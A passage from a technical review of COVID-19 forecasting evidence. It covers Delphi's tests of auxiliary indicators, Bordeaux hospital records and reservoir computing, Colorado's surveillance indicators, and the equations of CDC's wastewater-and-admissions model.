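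This is better evidence for forecasting than the 2020 fits, because the model had to predict later weeks, and it covers three diseases. But it is evidence for linking counties in general, not for using phone data specifically. A model without links has almost no local information about a county with no data, so almost any sensible way of using data from neighbouring counties should beat it. Comparing the spatial and non-spatial versions also doesn't show how much the reliability weights contributed.

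Other recent models link places without tracking phones. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) connects US states by the number of social media friendships between their residents. In its ablation tests, this information improved a neural network's forecasts of hospital admissions. *Model predicted human mobility explains COVID 19 transmission in urban space* divides cities into squares one kilometre wide and predicts the movement between them. The researchers report that the predicted movement was enough to reproduce complex patterns of epidemic growth, which could help countries where phone data are unavailable.

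*Modeling Disease Transmission Dynamics with Population-Weighted Spatial Inference for Wastewater-Based Epidemiology* (2026) links 15 Houston wastewater treatment plants by distance, weighted by population. Its model had 19% to 49% lower error, depending on the plant, than an existing model that handles each plant alone. The error measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which applies to a whole forecast distribution much as WIS applies to a set of intervals. Most of the gain came from other differences between the two models, and less came from the spatial link. The scores were also calculated on the data used for fitting, so they can't show whether the link improves forecasts. Running the South Carolina model with distances in place of mobility data would directly test whether the movement data are worth collecting.

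## Five extra indicators tested on US COVID-19 forecasts

In a 2021 study of US case forecasts, McDonald and colleagues of the Delphi group tested whether an extra indicator contains information that past case counts don't. They added one indicator at a time to a simple but competitive model and, with one exception, used only the data available on each forecast date. They largely avoided two problems in Chang and colleagues' test of phone data, which used movement figures from after the forecast date and a weak baseline.

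### The indicators

The researchers chose five COVIDcast indicators of events that usually happen before or at the same time as a positive test report. Three use insurance claims, two of them from the company Change Healthcare.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay in 2020 | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, symptoms | Share of outpatient visits mainly for COVID-like symptoms | 3–5 days | Heavy |
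| Change Healthcare, confirmed | Share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19 | 3–5 days | Heavy |
| Doctor visits | Same as the first, from other companies' claims | 3–5 days | Less heavy |
| Facebook survey | Share of people who know someone nearby who is ill | 2 days | Rare |
| Google searches | Searches about loss of smell or taste | At least a week | None expected |

The Google searches are the exception, because the researchers used final figures with no delay. Google began publishing these figures only in September 2020, and for the rest of the year they arrived at least a week late. The researchers reasoned that Google could publish faster, whereas claims depend on when doctors file them. This choice makes searches look more useful than they could have been at the time. But Google's privacy protections hid the figures for about two-thirds of regions on average, and the researchers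 entered zero for those regions, which probably reduced the measured benefit.

### The model with and without an indicator

The forecasts cover 306 hospital referral regions, groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. The smallest has about 125,000 people, and the one containing Los Angeles has more than 10 million. The target $Y$ is the number of new reported cases per 100,000 people per day, averaged over a week. For region $\ell$ on day $t$, the forecast $a$ days ahead is

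$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a})=\alpha+\sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{\ell,t-7j}+\sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{\ell,t-7j}$$

Here $X$ is the indicator, and $Q_\tau$ is a quantile, the level that cases should stay below with probability $\tau$. The model uses the current values of $Y$ and $X$ and their values from one and two weeks earlier. The comparison model leaves out the last sum and uses only past cases. Each model predicts seven quantiles (a median and the ends of three intervals) for every horizon from 7 to 21 days.

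The fitting method, quantile regression, penalises misses unequally. For the 90% quantile, it penalises an outcome above the prediction nine times as heavily as one equally far below it. The sum of these penalties across the seven quantiles is proportional to WIS, so the researchers trained the models on the same measure they used to evaluate them.

They refitted every model each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. Each fit pooled the latest 21 days of usable data from all regions, which gave 6,426 training examples. Pooling assumes that an indicator has the same relation to cases in every region. That assumption is doubtful for claims and searches, whose levels are not comparable between regions, and it probably made those indicators less useful.

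The second task was to predict hotspots, regions where weekly cases had grown by at least 25% from the week before. About 27% of the region-days in the test met this definition. The researchers used logistic regression, with weekly percentage changes instead of levels, and left out places with very few cases. They scored the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen non-hotspot, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

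### How revised data inflate accuracy

Revisions affected the case counts as well as the indicators. In late September 2020, the case rate for the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, showed a spike that was not corrected until 19 October. A forecaster in early October would have trained a model on that spike, but a researcher who downloaded the data a year later would not see it.

The researchers measured the effect by repeating the whole experiment with final data (*Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*). Seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher with the data available at the time than with final data. The difference shrank at longer horizons, where forecasts depend less on the last few days of data. An 8% difference is as large as most of the gains from adding an indicator.

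Using final data also changed the ranking of the indicators. The two symptom indicators based on claims, doctor visits and Change Healthcare, are supposed to measure the same thing. With final data, they performed almost identically and much better than past cases alone. With the data available at the time, doctor visits still helped, but the Change Healthcare indicator did no better than past cases alone. An agency that relied on the test with final data might have paid for an indicator that didn't improve its forecasts in real time.

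### Gains by indicator and horizon

All the models, including the one that used only past cases, beat a baseline that repeated the latest case rate. The best model's WIS was about 20% lower than the baseline's one week ahead and about 10% lower three weeks ahead. The table shows how adding each indicator to past cases changed accuracy. The p-values come from a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether an average difference in scores is larger than expected by chance, allowing for correlation between nearby days.

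| Indicator | Effect on case forecasts | Effect on hotspot prediction | p-value, mean WIS | p-value, geometric mean WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, symptoms | Almost none | Large gain | 0.177 | 0.072 |
| Change Healthcare, confirmed | Among the largest gains at short horizons | Among the largest gains | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Doctor visits | Among the largest gains at short horizons | Among the largest gains | 0.092 | 0.032 |
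| Facebook survey | Moderate gain, largest at long horizons | Moderate gain | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Google searches | Moderate gain | Moderate gain | 0.103 | 0.026 |

On mean WIS, only the survey passes the usual 5% significance threshold. (The supplement also lists doctor visits and searches as significant, which would require a threshold of about 10%.) Four of the five indicators pass on the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very large errors. Even the Change Healthcare symptom indicator does somewhat better than past cases alone on this measure, so a few large errors, probably caused by revisions, seem to have cancelled out its benefit on mean WIS.

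The indicators improved forecasts by 2.5% to 10% in most regions but made them much worse in a few isolated regions. Hotspots remained difficult to predict with any indicator. The best AUC in McDonald and colleagues' results was around 0.65, which means that, given one region that became a hotspot and one that did not, the model ranked the wrong one higher about a third of the time.

The indicators contained useful information that improved the forecasts. The researchers tested this because adding any extra variables to a regression, even if they are uninformative, can shrink the other coefficients and make the forecasts less erratic. They replaced each set of indicator values with one from a randomly chosen region and date, and the scrambled indicators gave essentially no improvement.

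### Lead time

A few per cent of WIS means little to a health official, so Delphi also expressed the gain in days. If $E(a)$ is a model's error $a$ days ahead, the extra lead time $L$ is the number that satisfies

$$E_{\text{with}}(a+L)=E_{\text{without}}(a)$$

*Can Symptoms Surveys Improve COVID-19 Forecasts?* (Tibshirani, 2020) used this measure in an earlier test on 440 US counties. Adding the Facebook survey to past cases reduced the median error of forecasts seven days ahead from 0.958 to 0.940. With the survey, forecasts 12 days ahead had the same median error as forecasts seven days ahead without it, a gain of five days. For forecasts 14 days ahead, the gain was three or four days.

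A 2% reduction in the error therefore amounted to five days of lead time, because the error rose slowly with the forecast horizon. With the survey, it rose from 0.940 at seven days to 0.975 at 14 days, or about 0.005 a day.

The five-day gain is relative to a naive forecast, which repeats the latest case rate. Tibshirani divided each error by the naive forecast's error over the same horizon, and the 12-day forecast with the survey beat the naive forecast by the same margin as the seven-day forecast without it. The naive forecast usually does worse at 12 days than at seven, so the 12-day forecast with the survey was probably further from the truth than the seven-day forecast without it.

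Tibshirani also used revised data. This may have made the survey look less valuable than it was, since revisions remove errors from the case counts but hardly change the survey. For the later study of all five indicators, McDonald's university, the University of British Columbia (UBC), reports a gain of about two to four days. That study's main results are also scaled by a naive forecast at each horizon, so the same caution probably applies.

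### Rising and falling cases

The indicators helped least when cases were about to rise, which is when forecasts are most valuable. The researchers divided their results by whether weekly cases at the target date had risen by at least 25%, fallen by more than 20%, or changed less than that. Most of the improvement came when cases were flat or falling. When cases rose, only the model with Google searches had a lower average WIS than the model with past cases alone. The models with claims data were sometimes much worse.

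The simple model also had more room for improvement when cases were falling. It tended to predict too many cases then, so it did poorly against the baseline, and the indicators helped lower its forecasts. When cases were rising, it already beat the baseline by a wide margin.

The training window may also have affected accuracy. For a forecast 21 days ahead, the newest training example pairs today's cases with an indicator value from three weeks ago. Forecasts made early in an autumn surge can therefore rely on coefficients fitted to data from late summer, when cases and doctor visits may have been related differently. In October 2020, the model using only past cases improved relative to all five indicator models.

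Part of the pattern comes from sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards. Suppose a region's cases are equally likely to rise or fall by 30%. A forecast centred on no change is reasonable, but it will be too low whenever cases rise and too high whenever they fall. A second model that always predicts slightly fewer cases will then look better in declines and worse in upswings, even if it uses no extra information. McDonald and colleagues found that in declines, an indicator model's advantage was strongly correlated with how much lower its median forecast was, so some of that advantage could come from lower forecasts in general. Lower forecasts can't explain the whole benefit, because the indicators also improved the average over all periods.

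The search indicator's advantage in upswings is plausible, since people can search for symptoms before they see a doctor or get tested. But searches were the only indicator the experiment used without a delay. A week-old search figure would be least useful when cases are climbing quickly, so the missing delay could account for much of the advantage. Rerunning the search model with a seven-day delay would show whether it does. The survey also helped during upswings in hotspot prediction, and its two-day delay was realistic.

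### Did the indicators lead cases?

The researchers also measured whether each indicator led cases at a given place and time. They took the 56 days before the target date, shifted the indicator by up to 15 days in either direction, and calculated its correlation with cases at each shift. They added up the statistically significant positive correlations at shifts where the indicator came first. In Charlotte in August and September 2020, doctor visits correlated significantly with cases three, four and five days later, but not with earlier cases.

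When cases were falling, a model that used an indicator tended to forecast better where that indicator led cases more. This relationship was weaker when cases were flat and weakest when they were rising. The indicators also led cases less when cases were rising, which the researchers consider a plausible reason the indicator models performed worse in those periods.

This evidence is fairly weak. Even during declines, the correlation between how strongly an indicator led and how much it improved forecasts was only around 0.1. Two unrelated series would have about a 32% chance of passing the significance threshold in at least one of 15 independent shifts, and smoothed daily data produce accidental correlations even more easily. The researchers also calculated the scores from final data up to the target date, so a forecaster could not have used them to decide when to trust an indicator.

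### Would a stronger model still gain?

The researchers retrained the simple model, which uses only past cases, on state data to compare it with entries in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It was competitive with the best models and beat the hub's ensemble at short horizons. At the state level, though, most of the indicators no longer helped. The simple model ranked in the middle of the indicator models, and only Google searches gave a clear improvement at every horizon.

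The researchers suggest that state case counts are less noisy than those for smaller regions, so a second measurement adds less. Suppose a region of 125,000 people reports 140 cases a week. Random variation alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 8%, and averaging it with an equally noisy, independent indicator would reduce this to 6%. A state of 5 million with the same case rate reports 5,600 cases, with a standard deviation of 1.3%. The same averaging would reduce this to 0.9%, which would hardly change a forecast. If this explanation is right, much of the indicators' benefit came from better estimates of current cases rather than early warning of future ones, and an agency could get some of the same benefit by smoothing its case data better.

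The regions where an indicator helped varied a lot between indicators. McDonald and colleagues think that carefully combining several indicators could work considerably better than using one, but they did not test this. In Tibshirani's earlier experiment, adding both the Facebook survey and a similar Google survey gave a slightly larger error than adding either alone, but that comparison covered only nine days in May 2020.

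Later research supports using search data for short-range forecasts. *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* reports that a search-based model of national cases consistently beat a naive forecast one and two weeks ahead, but did worse than it at three weeks. Changes in searches came only shortly before changes in cases, so forecasts further ahead had to rely on older, less informative search data. A version that also used clinic visits for influenza-like illness performed better at longer horizons.

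Two evaluations of the whole hub found that most models failed to beat a baseline when forecasting cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline on state-level forecasts. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 because of repeated failures like these. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) used a different error measure on forecasts four weeks ahead and found that about two-thirds of models did worse than assuming no change in cases.

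Of the 26 hub models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, seven used mobility data and seven used hospitalizations. Reinhart and colleagues report that Delphi's own forecasting systems drew on survey and claims signals. Neither evaluation isolates the contribution of these data. But the hub's forecasts failed most badly when cases were rising fast, which is also when four of the five indicators did not improve the simple model's forecasts. Adding those four to the hub's models would probably not have prevented the failures.

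### Reported cases as a target

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts reported cases, which depend on testing. If infections hold steady at 1,000 a day while expanded testing raises the share detected from 20% to 30%, reported cases rise from 200 to 300 a day. A survey that correctly shows no change in illness would then make the forecast worse, while a count of visits with confirmed COVID-19 would improve it because the count rises with testing. The confirmed-visit indicator may have done well at short horizons partly for this reason. Chharia and colleagues note that under-reporting forces a model to predict future reporting errors rather than actual infections.

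One solution is to predict something less dependent on testing. *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* focused on deaths because testing had been so irregular. From April 2020, it forecast deaths in several countries 7 and 14 days ahead, and the forecasts were considerably better when the model used search data as well as past deaths. This suggests that search data can predict more than who will get tested, although death counts have reporting problems too.

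*Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) used the same five indicators to estimate current infections rather than future cases. It trained a separate model on each indicator to match an infection curve that the researchers reconstructed by working backwards from reported cases. This corrects for the delay between infection and report, but it can't recover infections that no one reported. A random infection survey like England's would have been a better standard.

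Better case forecasts may also do little to improve forecasts of hospital demand. McDonald and colleagues suggest using case forecasts as inputs to hospital demand models, but Reich and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding recent case counts to hospital forecasts.

### The indicators since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the five-indicator comparison on data from 2024 to 2026, and an exact repeat is no longer possible. The Facebook survey stopped collecting responses in June 2022, and Johns Hopkins University, which supplied the case counts, stopped updating them in March 2023. Google's symptom search data were still available when Delphi tested them for its 2024–25 influenza forecasts. It is unclear whether all three claims indicators are still updated in their original form.

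In the closest recent test, Delphi's COVID-19 model forecast more accurately with data on emergency department visits than without it. This supports the general finding that data on recent medical visits can improve a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the five original indicators would still help.

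## Hospital records added to public data in Bordeaux and Colorado

A hospital's own records can reach a forecaster within a day, sooner than the insurance claims in Delphi's study, and they include staff notes on each patient. Ferté, Jouhet and colleagues (2022), in *The benefit of augmenting open data with clinical data-warehouse EHR for forecasting*, tested such records at Bordeaux University Hospital in France by forecasting how many patients with COVID-19 would be in the hospital 7 and 14 days later.

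### From clinical notes to daily predictors

Since 2017 the hospital has had a data warehouse, a database that combines records from its separate computer systems. The main table has one row for each fact about a patient, such as a diagnosis, laboratory result or procedure, so one simple query can count a day's positive tests.

To use the free text, the researchers read patients' charts and compiled dictionaries of the words staff used for COVID-19 and its symptoms, such as cough and shortness of breath. Software then counted how many notes from the emergency units and the ambulance service mentioned each term. If ambulance staff write 200 notes on a Monday and 12 mention a cough, the model receives both the count (12) and the share (6%). It also receives the rate of change, which is about 0.3 percentage points a day if the share was 4% a week earlier.

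A word search can make mistakes, such as counting "no cough" as a cough. A steady error rate does little harm, because the model is fitted to the relationship between the counts and later patient numbers. A change in how staff write their notes could do more harm.

For each series, the researchers added the mean, minimum and maximum over the past week and the rates of change over 3 to 14 days. This turned 159 predictors into 2,990, but they had only 199 days of data when the test began on 1 December 2020. They used an elastic net, a regression that chooses the coefficients that minimise

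$$\sum_t\Big(y_{t+h}-a-\sum_k b_k x_{k,t}\Big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_k|b_k|+\lambda_2\sum_k b_k^2$$

The first penalty, which ARGO also uses, sets most coefficients to zero. The second tends to spread weight across similar predictors, such as the mean and maximum of the same series, whereas the first alone might keep an arbitrary one. The researchers refitted the model every day until 17 January 2022, so the selected predictors could change.

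The elastic net's median error 14 days ahead was 9.4 patients. A random forest had an error of 13.0, a variant that learns from whole curves 13.5, and a Poisson version of the elastic net 15.3. A random forest predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't forecast more patients than the highest number in its training data, which is a serious weakness when a new wave is larger than the earlier ones.

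### What the clinical notes added

The researchers added the data sources in steps. The table shows the median error in patients, with the median relative error in brackets.

| Data in the model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own COVID-19 patients and tests | 9.0 (17.6%) | 15.9 (33.4%) |
| Plus patients and tests in the surrounding department, Gironde | 8.8 (17.1%) | 17.2 (31.8%) |
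| Plus weather | 7.5 (15.6%) | 11.6 (24.2%) |
| Plus emergency and ambulance notes and CT scans | 6.6 (13.9%) | 9.5 (19.4%) |
| Plus vaccination and variants | 6.7 (13.6%) | 9.4 (19.8%) |

Adding the notes and scans cut the relative error by 11% at 7 days and 20% at 14 days. The first row already uses the hospital's own counts, so the comparison measures only what the notes and scans add to them. The gain from adding the whole data warehouse to published totals could be larger, but it wasn't measured here.

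The gain is also uncertain. At 14 days, the 95% interval for the relative error is 14% to 34% without the notes and 10% to 30% with them. Both versions forecast the same days, so testing the daily differences would be more informative than comparing these two intervals.

Adding weather data reduced the 14-day error by 5.6 patients, compared with 2.2 for the notes. The order in which the sources were added may have favoured weather, because each source's figure counts only the improvement beyond the sources added before it. The data covered fewer than two full winters, so weather may also have mainly indicated the season. Smoothing the data over 21 days lowered the 14-day error by 2.5 patients, about as much as the notes did. The researchers chose the best settings using the same period on which they tested the model, so the published errors are probably a little too low.

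Hospital data are useful partly because they arrived after one day, while the department's figures took five. To estimate the effect of this four-day delay, Ferté and colleagues compared forecasts 7 and 11 days ahead, which had errors of 6.7 and 8.8 patients. The difference of 2.1 patients is more than twice the reduction in error from adding clinical notes to the 7-day forecast. A health agency might therefore gain as much by speeding up its existing reports as by analysing clinical notes.

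### When the notes helped

The researchers judged by eye, from their plots, that the notes helped most during the rise of November and December 2021, around the peak of April 2021, and during an outbreak inside the hospital in December 2020. Help during a rise would be valuable, since most of Delphi's five indicators gave none. It is also plausible, because emergency and ambulance notes describe people who are ill enough to seek care but may not yet have been admitted. However, the researchers also list late March 2021 among the model's errors, because it predicted April's decline about two weeks too early.

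Most of the remaining error came from recognising turning points late. The relation between positive tests and hospital patient numbers also kept changing. Positive tests rose ahead of patient numbers from June to December 2020, but the two peaked together in April 2021. In late summer 2021, positive tests surged without a similar rise in patients, probably because of vaccination, and the model predicted too many patients.

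Vaccination data hardly improved the forecasts. The number of vaccinated people only rises, and a linear model can't use it to account for the fall in admissions per positive test. Adding the product of vaccinations and tests lowered the 7-day error from 6.7 to 6.1 but raised the 14-day error from 9.4 to 9.7.

The forecast ranges were less useful than the central forecasts. The researchers set the ranges by a simple rule of plus or minus 10% at 7 days and 20% at 14 days. Since the median relative error at 7 days was 13.6%, at least half the outcomes must have fallen outside the 10% range. Even so, the rule had better coverage than ranges from a standard resampling method. The hospital used the model daily, alongside other indicators and clinicians' judgement.

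### Reservoir computing

An elastic net adds up the separate effects of its predictors, so a modeller has to supply any combination of them, such as tests multiplied by vaccinations. Reservoir computing generates many combinations at random:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,x_t+\alpha\tanh\left(W x_t+W_{\text{in}}\,u_{t+1}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the list of predictors and $x$ is the state of several hundred artificial neurons, called the reservoir. The matrices $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ contain random numbers that never change. The modeller fits only a penalised linear regression from $x$ to the outcome, which is fast. $\alpha$ controls how quickly the reservoir's past state fades. If it is 0.1, about half of today's state remains after a week, ignoring the links between neurons. Different random numbers give different forecasts, so the Bordeaux group takes the median forecast from 40 reservoirs.

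*Reservoir Computing in R* (Ferté, Ba and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with an elastic net and a baseline that assumes no change in patient numbers. From March 2021 to January 2022, the mean error 14 days ahead was 18.7 patients for the baseline, 16.4 for the elastic net and 14.8 for the best reservoir model. The elastic net therefore reduced the baseline's error by only 12%, and the reservoir model reduced it by 21%. The 2022 version of the elastic net had far more predictors and might have done better. All the models still predicted turning points poorly.

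The group had also applied reservoir computing to 409 predictors in *Reservoir Computing for Short High-Dimensional Time Series* (Ferté, Dutartre and colleagues, 2024). They chose among the predictors with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of predictors and settings, keeps those that forecast best, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats the process. The reservoir combined with the genetic algorithm outperformed a reservoir alone, an elastic net, gradient boosting and two kinds of neural network.

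With 409 predictors and only 586 days of data, such a search can easily find sets that fit well by luck. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Reservoir Computing with Genetic Algorithm for High-Dimensional SARS-CoV-2 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2024), increasing the random alteration in the search led to fewer predictors and a worse fit to the training data, but about the same error on the test data. The extra predictors had therefore mostly improved the fit to the training data. These comparisons show which method uses the data best, but they don't measure what the hospital records contribute.

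### Seven indicators in Colorado

Grover, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying real-time surveillance indicators*, asked which indicators best estimate the current level of admissions across Colorado, a task closer to nowcasting than to Bordeaux's two-week forecast. They estimated the final seven-day average of daily admissions. For most indicators, they used archived files the state had posted during the pandemic, or records that are rarely revised, so the model's inputs were roughly the data officials had at the time.

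For October 2020 to May 2023, they used an LSTM, a neural network that can retain information from earlier days. They trained it on two-thirds of the period and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third was used once for testing. The table shows the average error in admissions per day.

| Indicator | Error using only this indicator | Error using the other six |
|---|---|---|
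| Hospital census (occupied beds) | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Admissions as first reported | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Emergency visits with a COVID-19 diagnosis | 25.9 | 18.1 |
| Reported cases | 30.3 | 18.5 |
| Wastewater | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| Test positivity at 29 selected facilities | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| Test positivity statewide | 73.5 | 15.4 |

With all seven indicators, the error was 17.5, barely lower than with the census alone. The error fell by a third without the positivity data from the selected facilities, so adding a source can make a model less accurate.

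Removing both positivity measures gave an error of 16.6, higher than removing either one alone. Statewide positivity may be useful only when the other measure is absent, or the network's results may vary a lot from one fit to the next. If they do, a change of one or two admissions, including the increase of 1.6 from removing wastewater, means little. The test also used later data to estimate admissions in the first two periods, which nobody could have done at the time.

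The period from May 2023 to March 2024 was too short to train a neural network, so the researchers fitted ordinary regressions and measured how well they matched the data used to fit them. Emergency visits alone explained 93% of the variation in admissions, the census 91%, cases 90%, statewide positivity 70%, positivity at the selected facilities 63% and wastewater 59%. Emergency visits may have overtaken the census partly because hospitals had switched from daily to weekly census reports in March 2022.

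Removing case reports made almost no difference in this later period, when the other indicators were available. This fits with what Reich and colleagues found when they removed case counts. Grover and colleagues conclude that Colorado could stop collecting case reports and still estimate admissions, though they note that case reports were among the few data available in March 2020.

### Predictors that nearly measure the target

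The census did well in Colorado partly because it counts many of the same patients as the target. If $B$ is the number of occupied beds, $A$ is admissions and $D$ is patients who leave or die, then

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+A_t-D_t$$

When admissions are steady and patients stay seven days on average, the number of occupied beds is seven times the number of daily admissions, so 700 occupied beds imply 100 admissions a day. The second-best indicator, admissions as first reported, is an early version of the target. Many patients diagnosed with COVID-19 in the emergency department are admitted soon afterwards.

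This ranking is useful to a state that needs a substitute for admissions data, as Colorado might have when the federal reporting requirement lapsed at the end of April 2024. It is much less useful for judging early warning, because after May 2023 the census trailed admissions by seven days.

The order reverses when the target is occupied beds, which hospital admissions track more closely than case counts do. For the area around Austin, Texas, *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* reports a correlation of 0.95 between admissions and the number of occupied beds six days later, compared with at most 0.72 for case counts. Much of the higher correlation arises because admitted patients occupy those beds.

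Bordeaux's forecasts also count some patients who are already in hospital. If patients stay for ten days on average and have the same chance of leaving each day, half of today's patients will still be there in 7 days and a quarter in 14. The smaller overlap at 14 days may explain why the notes helped more at that horizon. At 7 days, current hospital numbers were the elastic net's most important predictors. At 14 days, tests in people over 60, weather and emergency data were also among the most important. Every version of the model already included the current number of patients, so the notes could not improve the forecasts just by repeating that number.

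An indicator can also lead the target without improving the forecast. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, a national comparison, found that emergency visits and test positivity both changed about four days before admission rates. In Colorado, positivity led admissions by four to six days during the emergency, but the network's forecasts were more accurate without it.

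In June 2025, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began accepting forecasts of COVID-19's share of emergency visits, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. Any model forecasting that share would use recent emergency data as its starting point rather than as an extra source.

### Using hospital records elsewhere

Hospital counts change when hospitals change their testing practices. Colorado's hospitals tested every patient until March 2022, and afterwards they were less likely to detect infections in people admitted for other reasons. This affected both the census and admissions, so one could still predict the other well even though both included a smaller share of infected patients.

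The Bordeaux researchers could identify some COVID-19 patients only from billing codes, which staff assign at the end of a stay. The researchers had no earlier versions of the data, so their test may have counted these patients from the day of admission, although a forecaster at the time would not have known about the infections until the patients left.

Counts from a single hospital are also small and affected by local events. Bordeaux recorded 2,561 COVID-19 hospitalisations in 88 weeks, or about 29 a week, so the outbreak on its wards in December 2020 was enough to disrupt the forecasts. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, notes that hospitals can open more intensive care beds or transfer patients. A transfer changes both hospitals' counts without any change in infections. Admissions are slow to reflect growth in infections among young people, according to *Understanding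 the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19 across successive waves*.

Because of privacy rules, the public version of the Bordeaux data replaces hospital counts below 10 with zero. The researchers therefore treated all values below 10 as 10 in the 2025 comparison, so the scores can't show whether a model detects a new wave while the hospital has only a few patients.

Another hospital would also need its own dictionaries, covering its language and its staff's abbreviations. Ferté and colleagues tried a model that doesn't need them, training it on all French departments and treating the hospital as one more department. The model had to leave out the clinical notes because no other department could supply them, but they report similar results. If its accuracy was also similar, public data from many places may be able to replace detailed records from one hospital, much as pooling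 data from states helped Flusion.

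## Wastewater added to hospital admissions

In Colorado, wastewater alone gave a poor estimate of hospital admissions, and removing it from a set of seven indicators barely changed the error. It might contribute more to a model that represents how infections lead to both virus in sewage and patients in hospital. In the talk *Lessons from wastewater*, CDC modeller Olesen (2023) expected that a model forecasting hospitalizations from wastewater alone would not demonstrably beat looking at the recent trend in hospitalizations. Olesen described combining wastewater with other signals as "difficult but full of promise".

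CDC's forecasting centre built wwinference, a model that fits wastewater and hospital admissions data together. CDC reasoned that the wastewater data could improve forecasts at critical times, such as the start of a surge.

### Infections as the common cause

wwinference is a renewal model with two likelihood terms, one for admissions and one for wastewater. CDC's *Model overview* gives the equations. New infections per person on day $t$ are

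$$I(t)=R(t)\sum_{\tau=1}^{15}I(t-\tau)\,g(\tau)$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the share of onward infections that happen $\tau$ days after a person's own infection. The reproduction number has two parts. The first changes once a week and tends to continue its recent trend:

$$\log R^u_w\sim N\left(\log R^u_{w-1}+\beta\left(\log R^u_{w-1}-\log R^u_{w-2}\right),\;\sigma_r^2\right)$$

Here $w$ is the week and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $R^u$ rose from 1.0 to 1.1 last week and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model predicts about 1.15 this week and 1.18 next week, levelling off near 1.21. Much of the forecast depends on this assumption because future weeks have no data.

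The second part lowers transmission when many people have recently caught the virus:

$$R(t)=R^u(t)\,\exp\left(-\gamma\sum_{\tau=1}^{15}I(t-\tau)\,g(\tau)\right)$$

It stands in for immunity, more cautious behaviour and public health measures. With $\gamma=90$, a typical value under the model's prior, it cuts the reproduction number by about 9% when 0.1% of people become infected each day.

Admissions usually cover a whole state, while each wastewater sample covers only the people connected to one treatment plant. The model therefore divides the state into one subpopulation for each sampled plant and one for everyone else. Each has its own epidemic, and all of them follow a shared trend:

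$$\log R^u_k(t)=\log R^u_0(t)+m+\delta_k(t),\qquad \delta_k(t)=\varphi\,\delta_k(t-1)+\epsilon_{kt}$$

$R^u_0$ applies to the people outside the sampled sewers (or to the largest plant's population, if the plants cover the whole state). The constant $m$ allows the sampled areas to differ from $R^u_0$ on average, and $\delta_k$ is the extra deviation of area $k$ in a given week. The prior for $\varphi$ averages about 0.05, so most of a local deviation should disappear within a week.

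State infections are the average across subpopulations, weighted by their size. If infections double in a catchment with a fifth of the population and stay level everywhere else, the state's infections rise by 20%. The model also uses the shared trend to estimate infections in unsampled areas, but admissions provide the only direct data on those areas.

Expected admissions per person are delayed infections multiplied by the probability that an infection leads to hospital:

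$$H(t)=\omega(t)\,p_{\text{hosp}}(t)\sum_{\tau=0}^{55}d(\tau)\,I(t-\tau),\qquad h_t\sim\text{NegBin}\left(nH(t),\phi\right)$$

The delay distribution $d$ has a mean of 12.2 days, $\omega$ adjusts for the day of the week, $n$ is the state's population and $h_t$ is the recorded number of admissions. England's transmission model used almost the same formula for deaths and admissions.

The expected concentration of virus at plant $i$, whose catchment is subpopulation $k$, spreads each infection over a shedding curve $s$:

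$$C_i(t)=\frac{G}{\alpha}\sum_{\tau=0}^{\tau_{\text{shed}}}s(\tau)\,I_k(t-\tau)$$

$G$ is the number of viral genomes an infected person sheds in total, and $\alpha$ is the wastewater each person produces in a day, about 380 litres. On a logarithmic scale, the shedding curve is a triangle:

$$\log_{10}s(\tau)=\begin{cases}V_{\text{peak}}\,\dfrac{\tau}{\tau_{\text{peak}}} & \tau\le\tau_{\text{peak}}\\[2ex] V_{\text{peak}}\left(1-\dfrac{\tau-\tau_{\text{peak}}}{\tau_{\text{shed}}-\tau_{\text{peak}}}\right) & \tau_{\text{peak}}<\tau\le\tau_{\text{shed}}\end{cases}$$

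The model then rescales the curve so that it adds up to 1. At the central values of the priors, shedding peaks five days after infection and ends after 17. The curve is much narrower on an ordinary scale than on a logarithmic one, because each step down the logarithmic scale is a tenfold drop. About 94% of the virus enters the sewer on days 4 to 7, and the average time of entry is 5.5 days after infection. In this model, virus in sewage therefore leads admissions by a little under a week.

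### Different plants, laboratories and detection limits

Two laboratories can test the same sewage and get different concentrations because they process samples differently. If one keeps finding 40 copies of the virus per millilitre where the other finds 80, the difference says nothing about infections. wwinference gives each combination of site $i$ and laboratory $j$ its own multiplier $M_{ij}$ and its own level of noise $\sigma_{ij}$:

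$$\log c_{ijt}\sim N\left(\log\left[M_{ij}\,C_i(t)\right],\;\sigma_{ij}^2\right),\qquad \log M_{ij}\sim N\left(0,\sigma_m^2\right)$$

Here $c_{ijt}$ is the measured concentration. The multipliers vary around 1, and the noise levels vary around a shared typical value, so the estimates for a plant with few samples rely partly on data from the other plants.

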